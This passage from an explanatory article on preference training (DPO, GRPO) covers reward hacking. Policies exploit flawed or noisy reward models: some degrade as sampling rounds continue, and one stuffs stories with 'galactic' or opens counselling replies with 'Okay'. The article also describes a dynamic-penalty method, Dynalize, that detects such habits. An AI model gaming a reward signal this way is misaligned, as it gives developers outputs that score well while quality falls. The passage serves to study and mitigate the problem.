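
The score rises throughout, while the true reward rises and then collapses. A weak optimiser might never find the flaw, since fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight samples from the reference policy would contain the nonsense reply, but a strong one eventually finds and exploits it. Alignment collapse is a version of this problem in which retraining the reward model makes its errors worse.

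Zhang and colleagues deliberately produced the effect by flipping some of the preference labels. The table gives the same average win rates as before.

| Share of labels flipped | None | 30% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Offline DPO with the reward model's probabilities | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| DPO on new samples, round 1 | 41.2 | 40.9 | 19.3 |
| Round 2 | 61.8 | 44.2 | 12.8 |
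| Round 3 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

Each round of sampling improved the policy when the labels were clean, but made it worse when 45% of them were flipped. After the last round with flipped labels, the policy beat the starting model only 17% of the time. Offline DPO learned almost nothing from the same labels, but still beat the starting model 52% of the time. The sampling runs also used DPO, so the danger comes from sampling against a bad reward model, regardless of the training loss.

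Reward models trained on real preferences have subtler flaws. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on user prompts, the AlpacaEval win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 32.0% to 62.8%, but accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Adding math problems with checked answers to the training raised both scores, to 65.6% on AlpacaEval and 57.3% on MATH500.

He and colleagues measured how often each policy's implicit reward agreed with held-out human labels. For the online methods, agreement fell below 50% at large KL divergences. This is only an indirect warning sign, because implicit rewards can score stored responses incorrectly even when the policy generates good ones.

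#### Penalties that change during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* measured the problem in 2026 with a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and a GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. One model learned to reply as a counsellor, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences, and another learned to write stories, using one fitted to readers' preferences. Both trained for 200 steps, in groups of 16 responses.

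The paper's remedy, Dynalize, works alongside the reward model:

1. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent responses and their scores, and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage.
2. It writes a description of any new habit, which joins a list of active penalties.
3. A smaller model checks every response against the list, and each match costs 0.5 of reward.
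4. A penalty leaves the list once the policy no longer triggers it.

| | Counselling benchmark, best | Counselling benchmark, step 200 | Writing benchmark, best | Writing benchmark, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising after benchmark results began to fall. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. Some of these patterns also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model did not score.

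Dynalize slowed the decline but didn't remove it, since both of its runs also ended below their best results. Stopping early would have recovered much of the difference in counselling, where the unpenalised model's best result was 3.69. But stopping early requires an outside benchmark that can detect the decline, and the penalised runs still reached higher peaks. Dynalize also depends on a language model that can identify bad habits. Retraining the reward model on the habits Dynalize found did not by itself prevent hacking.

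### What developers report using

Developers report using both approaches, often in sequence. According to its 2024 report, Meta trained Llama 3 with several rounds of fine-tuning and DPO. It also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better. Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5, from the same year, describes using offline DPO mainly for tasks such as mathematics and code, then GRPO with a reward model for qualities such as helpfulness. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 describes using GRPO for both purposes. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

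In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, GRPO gave better final results when it started from Tülu 3 models trained with DPO after fine-tuning than when it started from models that were only fine-tuned. A team can therefore begin with direct preference training, which takes less compute, and save GRPO's sampling for rewards it trusts.
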